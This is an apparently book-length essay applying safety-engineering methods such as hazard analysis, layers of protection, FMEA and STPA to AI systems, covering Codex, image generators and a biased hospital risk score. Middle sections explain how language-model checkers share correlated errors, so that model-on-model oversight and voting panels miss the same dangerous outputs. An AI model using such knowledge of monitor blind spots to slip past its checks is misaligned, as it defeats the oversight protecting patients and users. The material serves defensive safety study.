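OpenAI's 2022 paper *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, by Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, was an early hazard analysis of a language model. It examined Codex, which wrote computer code. The analysis resembled a preliminary system hazard analysis, in which engineers list and rank sources of hazard, and did not use HAZOP's guide words.

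The hazard analysis began with tests of what Codex could do, because nobody yet knew how such models failed. It then defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors with serious consequences. It rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

One hazard was that Codex would add more bugs when a programmer's code already contained some. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 2B, which their scheme defined as unacceptable and a reason to stop operations. With controls such as software that scans code for flaws, they rated it 2C, which senior managers could choose to accept. The decision therefore depended on lowering the probability rating from B to C, which was largely a matter of judgement because there was little data to base it on.

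Khlaaf and colleagues rated the risk that Codex would help build aerospace or weapons systems as 1E because it could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. Coding models have long since become able to handle more than that. They rightly recommended testing Codex's capabilities continuously, since a rating based on what a model cannot do becomes outdated when the model improves.

### Deviation from what?

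The bug hazard also shows why a model's design intent is hard to state. Codex learned from existing code, where faulty code is often followed by more faulty code. Adding bugs was therefore correct behavior if Codex was meant to continue a program as people usually would, but a failure if it was meant to help the programmer.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for engineers to say what the system is deviating from. For the clinic, "more" means more than the prescription. But a frightened patient, a nursing student and a novelist might all ask a general-purpose model about the side effects of a heart drug, and the right amount of detail is different for each. Without knowing who is asking, a HAZOP team cannot say whether an answer contains more or less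 than it should.

*EHAZOP* avoids this problem by measuring deviations from what the user expects. That is reasonable for a robot in someone's home, but a patient may expect the wrong thing. Someone who asks for antibiotics to cure a cold should get an answer they don't expect.

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave. McDermid and colleagues note that OpenAI's includes aims such as benefiting humanity and rules such as protecting people's privacy. A team could identify causes of "less privacy" and safeguards against it, but "less benefit to humanity" is too vague for that.

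McDermid and colleagues propose that the developer of a general model describe the broad ways in which it goes wrong, and that each organisation using the model ask how those failures could cause harm in its own setting. For instance, a developer might report that a model does worse on cases unlike its training data, and the clinic would then ask which of its patients are unusual. This puts the questions to the people who can answer them, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that people working by hand could keep up with the number of uses and the pace of change.

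### The arithmetic of layers

Once a HAZOP team has found a hazard, engineers have to decide whether the safeguards against it are sufficient. In layer of protection analysis, they take the frequency $f_0$ of the event that starts the trouble and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

If a reactor loses its cooling once in 10 years, operators miss the alarm one time in 10, and the relief system fails one time in 100, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years. Engineers may count a safeguard as a layer only if it can stop the accident on its own, does not depend on the other layers or on whatever started the trouble, and can be tested. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that rely on the same thermometer count as one layer.

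The rule is strict because even a little dependence changes the result. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. With $p$ for the failure probability and $\beta$ for the shared fraction,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 + \beta p = 0.009^2 + 0.001 = 0.001081,$$

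or about 1 in 925. That is some eleven times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard of the same kind, exposed to the same cause, would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. If all three were independent, it would be one in a million.

The same calculation applies to a chat system. Suppose a national health service's model answers 10 million questions a day, and one in every 1,000 answers it drafts is dangerous. Two automatic checks examine each draft, and each misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the checks are independent, one dangerous answer a day reaches a patient. If a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that makes the other check miss the same answer, about 11 a day reach patients.

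### How Bhopal lost its layers

By December 1984, managers at Bhopal had shut down the refrigeration and raised the alarm's threshold. The flare tower was out of service because a length of corroded pipe was missing, and the scrubber was on standby.

Two shared causes explain most of this. The plant was losing money, so managers cut spending on refrigeration, staff and maintenance in the same period. Its designers had also sized the scrubber, flare tower and water curtain for small leaks, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped. Better maintenance would have dealt with the first cause, but the release was far too large for any of those three safeguards, even in perfect order.

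Both causes have counterparts in a chat system. A company that wants faster or less cautious answers may relax several checks at once, as Bhopal's managers did. The checks may also share a limitation from the start. If a medicine goes on sale after all the models' training data was collected, neither the model that writes the answer nor the models that check it will have information about its dangers.

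### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers have long hoped that if several teams write the same program, the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

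Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of even one such input in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a billion, by a rough calculation from their failure rates.

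The student programmers had not copied each other. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make mistakes at the same points in a difficult problem, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, so professionals might make fewer or different mistakes. But the experiment did not show that using several versions is useless. Downer reports that, in later experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would have been.

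Some engineers of the time also proposed using a second program for testing. They would run both versions on many inputs and accept every output on which the two agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers by hand. Developers now do much the same when they use one language model to grade another.

### Language models that err alike

Developers train language models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among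 the wrong options at random. In the other collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Models should agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting and people fall for them too. Whatever the reason, a second model that falls for the same wrong answer does not protect the patient. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Better models make fewer mistakes, but another model is less likely to catch those that remain.

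Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

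$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

This number could not rise above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, however many similar models joined the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. These figures overstate the problem a little, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But a test of choosing the better of two answers gave a similar result of about two independent votes.

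In a test on Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not reliably identify it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Using different models helped somewhat, but their programs still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

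How often pairs of models fail together is not enough to predict how often all the models in a large group will. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. The true excess may be smaller, because an error in the answer key would make all 67 models appear to fail. With only 17 cases, the margin of error on the 5.2 per cent is also wide, from 3 to 8 per cent.

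### When one model checks another

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false statement. If they do so separately at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checkers wrongly accept 10 and 5 per cent of false statements, and their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false statements will pass both. That share rises to a maximum of 5 per cent if the weaker checker also accepts every false statement that the better one accepts. If the health service's two checks share a tenth of their failures, the correlation between those failures is about 0.1.

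Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with freely available weights and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written verdicts. With that correlation, two checks that each miss one dangerous answer in 100 would both miss about one in 390, and 26 dangerous answers a day would reach patients instead of one. This estimate is rough because the models in the study erred far more often than one time in 100, and the correlation may be different for better checkers.

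Gorbett and colleagues found that a common remedy, choosing a checker from another company, helped less than expected. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Each checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family, so a developer should not accept a much worse checker just because it is different.

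They also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "five is less than nine" and "five is more than nine". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test can't detect when both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is the more dangerous mistake in a clinic.

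The clinic should also measure a checker's miss rate on errors that the clinic's own model makes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge scored less accurate models too highly, partly because it marked a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A checker that catches 99 of 100 errors planted by a pharmacist may therefore catch far fewer of the errors made by the clinic's model.

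A better second layer would work differently from the first. Downer describes backup instruments that use different inputs, such as temperature for one and pressure for another. The clinic could use ordinary software to compare the dose in each answer with the prescription. This software doesn't read the patient's question, so it can't misread it as the language model might. But an error in the prescription would affect both the software and the model.

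None of this arithmetic applies to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the cases in which the safeguards fail, so the failures are not random. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider probability calculations impractical for language-model systems, especially against opponents who adapt, and recommend more than 100 strategies that do not need them, including using several layers of defence. A company can have good reasons to add a layer even if it can't say how much safer the layer makes the system.

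### Removing the hazard

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, argued afterwards that companies relied too much on controlling dangerous materials and should try to have less of them. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. They keep smaller stocks, use less dangerous substances, run processes under milder conditions and simplify the plant.

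Such changes were possible at Bhopal. Union Carbide used methyl isocyanate only to make a pesticide, so the plant could have used it as fast as it made it instead of storing tonnes. The same pesticide can also be made by combining the raw materials in a different order, which never produces methyl isocyanate but still requires phosgene, also a poison gas. Without a tank of methyl isocyanate, the scrubber and flare tower failing together would not have mattered.

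Varshney used the term "inherently safe" for models simple enough for people to inspect. Kletz's idea is stricter, because a hazard that people can see is still there. The clinic could limit the language model to choosing which pharmacist-approved passage to show. The model could still show the wrong passage, but it could not invent a dose. The clinic could also prevent the system from changing prescriptions or ordering medicines, so that a bad answer could do harm only if a person failed to catch it.

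Removing a hazard from the model itself is harder. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a model may infer some of it from what remains. An engineer can confirm that a tank is empty by looking inside, but a tester who finds no trace of some knowledge in a model can't be sure that it is absent. Some dangerous knowledge is also needed for safety, since a model needs information about overdoses to warn a patient about one.

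Removing a hazard in one place may also increase it elsewhere. A chemical plant that keeps smaller stocks may need more deliveries by road. A clinic's system that shows only approved passages won't be able to answer many reasonable questions, and some patients will take them to a general-purpose chatbot that has no record of their prescription.

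## An image generator examined by failure analysis and hazard analysis

A text-to-image model, which learns from captioned pictures to draw whatever a user describes, has no written design that a team could check for deviations. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) therefore applied FMEA and STPA to the work around the model rather than to the model itself. They examined how a company filters the training data and builds the model into a product, and how an artist uses that product. Both methods turned up plausible problems, including some they had not seen anyone discuss. The trial did not test whether those problems later happened.

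### The set-up

The researchers, from Google Research and McGill University, first gathered information. They held three 90-minute workshops where fifteen professional artists from six countries discussed how they used image generators and what harm they feared. They also interviewed eight people who built, tested or released such models, for one hour each. For the data filters, they relied on a public description of the data behind Google's Parti model.

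The lead author then carried out six analyses, using each of the two methods at each of the three stages. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and three co-authors commented on the drafts. No product team took part. Four of the authors had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They followed the standard procedures unchanged to test whether methods designed for crashes and meltdowns could also be used to identify social harm.

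### FMEA: a filter that removes new words

The data passed through six filters, which removed sensitive records, non-English text, adult pictures, captions associated with adult content, captions that did not match their pictures, and captions that were mostly numbers. For each filter, the analyst asked whether it might fail completely, work only partly, do too much, or do something unintended.

This table describes a failure involving the language filter. The failure and its effect come from the trial, while the cause, the control and the scores are illustrative.

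| Step | Question | Answer for the language filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | What should this part do? | Remove captions that are not in English |
| 2. Failure mode | How could it go wrong? | It also removes new English words and words used by particular social groups |
| 3. Effect | What would follow, and how severe is it? | The model cannot draw what those words describe, so artists from those groups stop using it (severity 6) |
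| 4. Cause | Why would it happen, and how likely is that? | The filter recognises English by comparing captions with older text (occurrence 7) |
| 5. Control | How would anyone notice, and how hard is that? | Someone who knows the words reads a sample of the deleted captions (detection 8) |
| 6. Priority | How urgent is it, and what should change? | 6 × 7 × 8 = 336 out of 1,000; keep captions that the filter is unsure about |

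New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the filter's mistakes would mostly affect those groups. An ordinary test could easily fail to reveal this. If the test captions had gone through the same filter, they would lack the same words, and the model would score well on the remaining captions.

### The risk priority number

The figure in the last row is the risk priority number, which analysts use to decide what to fix first:

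$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

Here $S$ is the severity of the effect, $O$ is how likely the cause is to occur, and $D$ is how hard the failure is to detect, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

Multiplying the scores can hide a grave failure. Scores of 9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 × 5 both give 90, but the first might be a rare leak of people's medical photographs and the second a frequent, slight blur in the generated images. They rank equally because a high occurrence score can offset a low severity score.

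A more serious problem is that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The product would be the expected harm only if the scores were actual probabilities and measurements of harm.

The trial's own scores for the sensitive-data filter illustrate this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
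|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data is removed | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Only some sensitive data is removed | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data is removed too | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The worst failure has the lowest number, so a team working down the list would deal with a training set that was too small before one full of private records. This order can be defended because the model's developers are supposed to check for the filter before training starts and would easily notice that it was missing. But the order then depends on a check that somebody might skip. If the analyst had scored detection as 3 instead of 2, the first failure would have scored 120 and ranked above the third.

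The direction of the detection scale is also easy to get wrong. A high score should mean that a failure is hard to detect, as Rismani and colleagues describe it in the image-generator trial. Their companion interview study describes the scale the other way, as running from least to most likely to be detected. A team that followed the second description would give lower priority to failures that were harder to notice. Reversing the three detection scores above, so that 2 becomes 9 and 5 becomes 6, gives priority scores of 360, 378 and 504, and the removal of harmless data would then come first.

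In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that puts the most weight on severity. Teams that still use the number can get some of the same protection by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, even if its risk priority number is low.

### STPA: requirements that arrive too late

STPA starts from what people could lose and works back to who could prevent it. In the trial's data-processing example, a responsible-AI team decided what the training data should and should not contain, and a product team built the filters.

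| Step | What the analyst does | Answer for the late requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Lists the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them | Losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation; hazards of training data that is poor, harmful or unrepresentative |
| 2. Control structure | Draws who controls what, and what feedback comes back | The responsible-AI team sets requirements for the product team, which designs and adjusts the filters |
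| 3. Unsafe control actions | Asks when giving, withholding or mistiming each action, or keeping it up for the wrong length of time, would create a hazard | The responsible-AI team sets its filtering requirements too late, which can lead to all three hazards |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Asks why that might happen, and writes requirements to prevent it | The team has too little time to review the data before launch |

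In this example, the harm comes from the order of events, even if the written requirements are excellent and the filters work exactly as the product team designed them to.

The later paper *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives a lack of time before launch as one reason a safety filter might be badly designed. The obvious remedy is a rule that training cannot start until the requirements are ready. It would let the responsible-AI team delay a launch, so adopting it is a decision about power within the company as well as about engineering.

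The researchers based the list of losses on what artists and developers said they valued. It omits the privacy and dignity of the people shown in the pictures, which is a serious gap. The STPA links harmful training data to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. If the generator made a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent, this would count in the STPA as a loss of quality and reputation, but not as a loss to her. The FMEA did better here because the researchers considered each failure's effects directly and mentioned harm to mental health.

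The list also omits artists' income. Many artists object to companies using their work as training data, but the analysis started after the company had obtained its pictures, so it did not cover consent. In the 2024 paper, Rismani and colleagues recommend finding losses through regulations, published lists of harms, and research with affected communities, but they kept the same six losses for the image generator.

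### What each method found

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | 14 | 16 |
| End use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data processing had clear social or ethical consequences. The other ten affected the quality of the pictures or how well they matched the text. Often one failure had both kinds of effect. For example, a generator that draws only Western subjects well performs poorly on other subjects and is unfair to the people who describe them.

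The two methods found partly different problems, though their totals were equal. Both caught the removal of new words, but only STPA caught the late requirements. At the integration stage, STPA also exposed a missing feedback loop. The product team adjusted the model, while the responsible-AI team designed the filter that checked finished pictures. The product team never saw what the filter had blocked, so it could keep setting the wrong limits on the model without finding out. For the end-use stage, the researchers imagined a filmmaker preparing storyboards for a client. STPA drew attention to the client, whose instructions might be late, unclear or too restrictive.

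Part of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the two analyses. For data processing, their FMEA listed six filters but no steps in which people agreed on anything. If "agree on the filtering requirements" had been on the list, an analyst would probably have identified doing it too late as a possible failure. STPA's advantage is that analysts must identify who controls each process, which makes teams harder to leave out, though Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can still omit them.

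The trial also cannot show how much either method contributed. One person carried out all six analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the next, and nobody spent a similar 10 to 12 hours on ordinary brainstorming for comparison. The researchers counted a problem as new if they knew of no earlier discussion of it. This is a reasonable test of originality, but it does not measure how likely the problem is. Outsiders cannot easily judge the lists either, because the appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions for data processing and for product integration, and all eight belong to integration.

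### What practitioners expected

For the companion study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the summer of 2022 to find out whether people in the industry would use these methods. The interviewees assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten. The answers are therefore first impressions, mostly from people with no background in safety engineering.

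They wanted structure because their existing work had little. They didn't even share a definition of risk. Some meant harm to users, others a breach of the company's published principles, and others a violation of human rights. Many liked that FMEA goes through a product function by function, and that STPA begins with people who could be hurt and then gives a fixed set of ways an action can become unsafe.

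Their doubts were mainly about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. In some companies, ethical review was optional. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that a company might need to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed the harder method to introduce because it was less familiar and needed more cooperation between teams. Several interviewees wanted evidence that it worked before putting effort into it, a fair request that the image-generator trial only partly met.

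They also worried about the scores. One researcher said you may not know whether a future harm is 10 or 90 per cent likely. An FMEA still requires a number, and the resulting risk priority number makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

General-purpose models made it difficult even to start either analysis. An FMEA begins with a list of the system's functions, but one researcher pointed out that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, with no boundaries between them. For an STPA, the analyst first has to decide where the diagram ends, and the interviewees were unsure how to do that for a model with no defined use or many uses, or for harm to the environment.

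The 2023 trial avoided this difficulty by choosing one use. Its findings about a filmmaker and a client are little help in assessing what happens when a teenager makes a picture of a classmate. In the 2024 paper, Rismani and colleagues explain that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. Someone can then step in at the prompt, the filters or the decision to publish. This is sensible, but a company would have to repeat the work for every important use, and it does not know all of them in advance.

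Neither method can determine whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Analysts could make it somewhat safer without answering the objection that nobody should automate that judgement.

### Eight earlier interviews

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic had already encountered many of the same obstacles in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). They approached 37 people and interviewed eight for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. The researchers suspected that others declined because they worried about legal liability, and two of the eight asked to see the questions first.

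All eight interviewees thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal, tracked process at their own company. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which made it hard to keep the analysis up to date as the product changed. One interviewee had developed a new method, and the company liked its reasoning but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another said that as soon as a review was finished, it was time to start again. Some companies had a reason not to look for hazards, because a recorded hazard could later count against them.

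Interviewees also described a team that left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know the most about how users misunderstand a product. More encouragingly, one company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure that later occurred.

Martelaro and colleagues concluded that the existing methods did not meet practitioners' needs and called for better tools, while Rismani and colleagues thought the methods could be adapted if companies changed their incentives. The smaller of the two studies deserves more weight than its size suggests, because several of its interviewees had tried to use or teach hazard analysis.

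Better tools would probably not be enough, though. Martelaro's interviewees said that teams carried out formal analyses mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where they had to comply with standards. Companies there put up with slow, awkward methods because of those requirements. Without them, a machine learning company may well skip the analysis even if better tools make it quick and pleasant.

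### Later trials by hand

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three systems: a Dutch program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that sets insulin doses, and the image generator again. They found that STPA's four steps still applied, but that analysts had to interpret them differently for machine learning.

Each part of an ordinary control diagram has a fixed place, but the sepsis program's place depends on hospital policy. Doctors are in control if they are free to ignore its alarms, but if the hospital requires them to act on the alarms, the program in effect controls the doctors, even if its designers describe it as decision support. An analyst who diagrams only the case where doctors are in control will miss the hazards that arise when the program is.

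Rismani and colleagues also added a loss scenario that conventional STPA rarely considers, in which a model changes but its safeguards stay the same. For example, a developer might retrain an image generator to draw realistic faces but keep an output filter that checks only for the older model's problems. The analysis therefore has to be part of every major update, which raises the complaint about pace again.

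The researchers compared the hazards they found with published work and expert opinion, and students in a graduate course tried out the guidelines. These checks can reveal confusing instructions and implausible hazards, but not whether the analysis missed the most important hazard.

Other papers have extended these methods. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, an early case study, applied STPA to US states' prescription monitoring programmes, several of which rely on a learned risk score. *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness among the losses that an STPA can cover.

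*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to current systems, including AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The failures it covers include changes to a tool's interface, faults in the documents a model searches, errors in planning, and breakdowns in communication between agents. It also covers human causes, such as unclear rules about when to call for help. A single cause can contribute to failures at several levels of the system, which is hard to capture in FMEA because the method treats failures one row at a time. For example, an outdated document might lead one agent to make a mistaken plan that then misleads three others, and an analyst could record four modest failures without noticing that they would occur together.

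### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive. The data-processing analysis covered four control actions. Each can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 16 questions, some with more than one answer. A real product may have hundreds of control actions. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried using language models for some of the work.

An early experiment, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking in cars. In one version, which represented experts who trust the model completely, the experts gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the system and the method and left the rest to it. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* rejects this approach because the answers to a single request often lack a consistent structure and are hard to trace.

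*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) states that practitioners seldom look for hazards in products that use machine learning before harm occurs, and proposes using language models to support safety engineering for them.

A language model can quickly list many more hazards than a person would. The guidelines by Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with four to six losses and two to six hazards. A longer list may include people whom a small team would forget, such as those shown in an image generator's pictures. But somebody has to judge the list, and at five minutes each, reading 1,000 hazards would take about 83 hours, longer than all six analyses of the image generator together. Merging similar hazards first would save much of that time, but it risks merging an unusual hazard into a common one.

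Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that uses language models to complete parts of an STPA analysis. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had made for real systems, and reported high accuracy. This is good evidence that the software can save time, but weaker evidence about safety, because a language model that repeats the engineers' omissions can still agree closely with them.

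Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a model may skip questions. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply. This guarantees that the analysis covers every listed action, but a language model also writes the list of controllers. If it omits the responsible-AI team, there will be no slot for that team's late requirements.

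They also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as references to nonexistent safety standards, requirements too vague to test, and reports sent out with unresolved errors. They then had pairs of models analyse the tool's design, with instructions that already contained the rules drawn from these hazards. A strong pair recovered all eight rules for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. The quality of an automated analysis therefore depends heavily on which model a company uses.

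Checking one model's analysis against another's is difficult because models may describe the same item in different words. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement between models only because they named the same controllers differently. A later version matched items by shared words. When Tetteh and colleagues matched them by meaning instead, measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Even real agreement may be misleading, since language models tend to make the same mistakes and could overlook the same hazard.

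Reviewers may find these mistakes hard to spot. Topcu, Husain and Ofsa (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, compared systems-engineering documents written by language models with documents written by experts. When the models were carefully prompted, text-analysis software could not tell the two apart, but the models' documents had serious faults that were difficult to detect. The study did not include hazard analyses, though they are the same sort of orderly technical text.

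According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models give inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection in FMEA, so people need to check the results. Since a one-point change can reorder the priorities, a team that ran the same model twice might fix different things first.

A team can reduce these risks by writing its own list before looking at the model's. The model's list may then add a stakeholder the team forgot, without determining what the team focuses on. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the language model as support for the early stages of a study, in this case of a portable water-production system.

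### Agreement and prediction

Most of these checks compare one forecast with another. Rismani and colleagues compared their lists with published research, Raeisdanaei's team used engineers' analyses for comparison, and Tetteh's team compared models with each other. Testing whether an analysis can predict harm requires comparing it with later incidents. Rismani's team recognised this difficulty, since their lists described failures that had not yet occurred.

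*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) starts instead with real incidents and sorts them using ideas from FMEA and STPA. This shows that the ideas are useful for describing harm after it happens. Predicting harm is much harder, because once an incident is known, an analyst can nearly always find a function that failed or a controller that acted too late.

One well-known incident shows how loose a match can be. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini model's generation of pictures of people after it had drawn racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. One entry in the 2023 lists describes a product team setting limits on the model that stop users from creating the pictures they want. This fits the incident fairly well, but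 it would fit almost any unwanted restriction equally well, so Google could not have used it to identify which restriction to examine.

A proper test would need a dated list of hazards, specific enough to be proved wrong, and judges who had not helped to write it. The judges would count how many later incidents were on the list, then do the same for a list that another team had brainstormed in the same number of hours. If a company reads the list and fixes a hazard, the harm never happens, and the entry looks like a false alarm. The fairest test would therefore use lists that no company had acted on.

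The older industries have not fully settled this question either. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who doubt the usefulness of some hazard-analysis methods because little is known about how practitioners use them. But an airline regulator can compare a hazard analysis with decades of accident records, while the makers of image generators have no similar record. They can still use a list of hazards to choose easy improvements, such as getting the filtering requirements to the product team on time, which is worth doing even if the delay would never have hurt anyone. But a long list is weak evidence that the team has found the hazards that matter.

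## A hospital risk score that worked as specified and did harm

The image-generator trial had no record of harm to compare with its lists, but researchers have measured the harm done by a risk score that American hospitals used in the 2010s. The software predicted patients' medical costs accurately, as its developer intended. Hospitals used the predictions to decide who needed extra care, and Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get it.

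### How the hospital used the score

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should have a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3 per cent forward for the programme, and asked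 doctors to consider it for patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to examine this commercial software more closely than outsiders usually can. They had its inputs, its scores, the target it was trained to predict, and data on the patients' later health.

### Equal scores, unequal health

They compared Black and White patients who had the same score $R$. A score means the same thing for both groups, with respect to some outcome $Y$, if the average outcome is equal:

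$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

When $Y$ was cost, this was nearly true. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

It was false when $Y$ was illness. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital began putting patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Counting conditions is a crude measure of health, but laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

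The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated Black patients' illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insured people may still lack transport or time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently or fail to win their trust. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Their average costs were higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, so the lower spending appears only in comparisons of equally ill patients.

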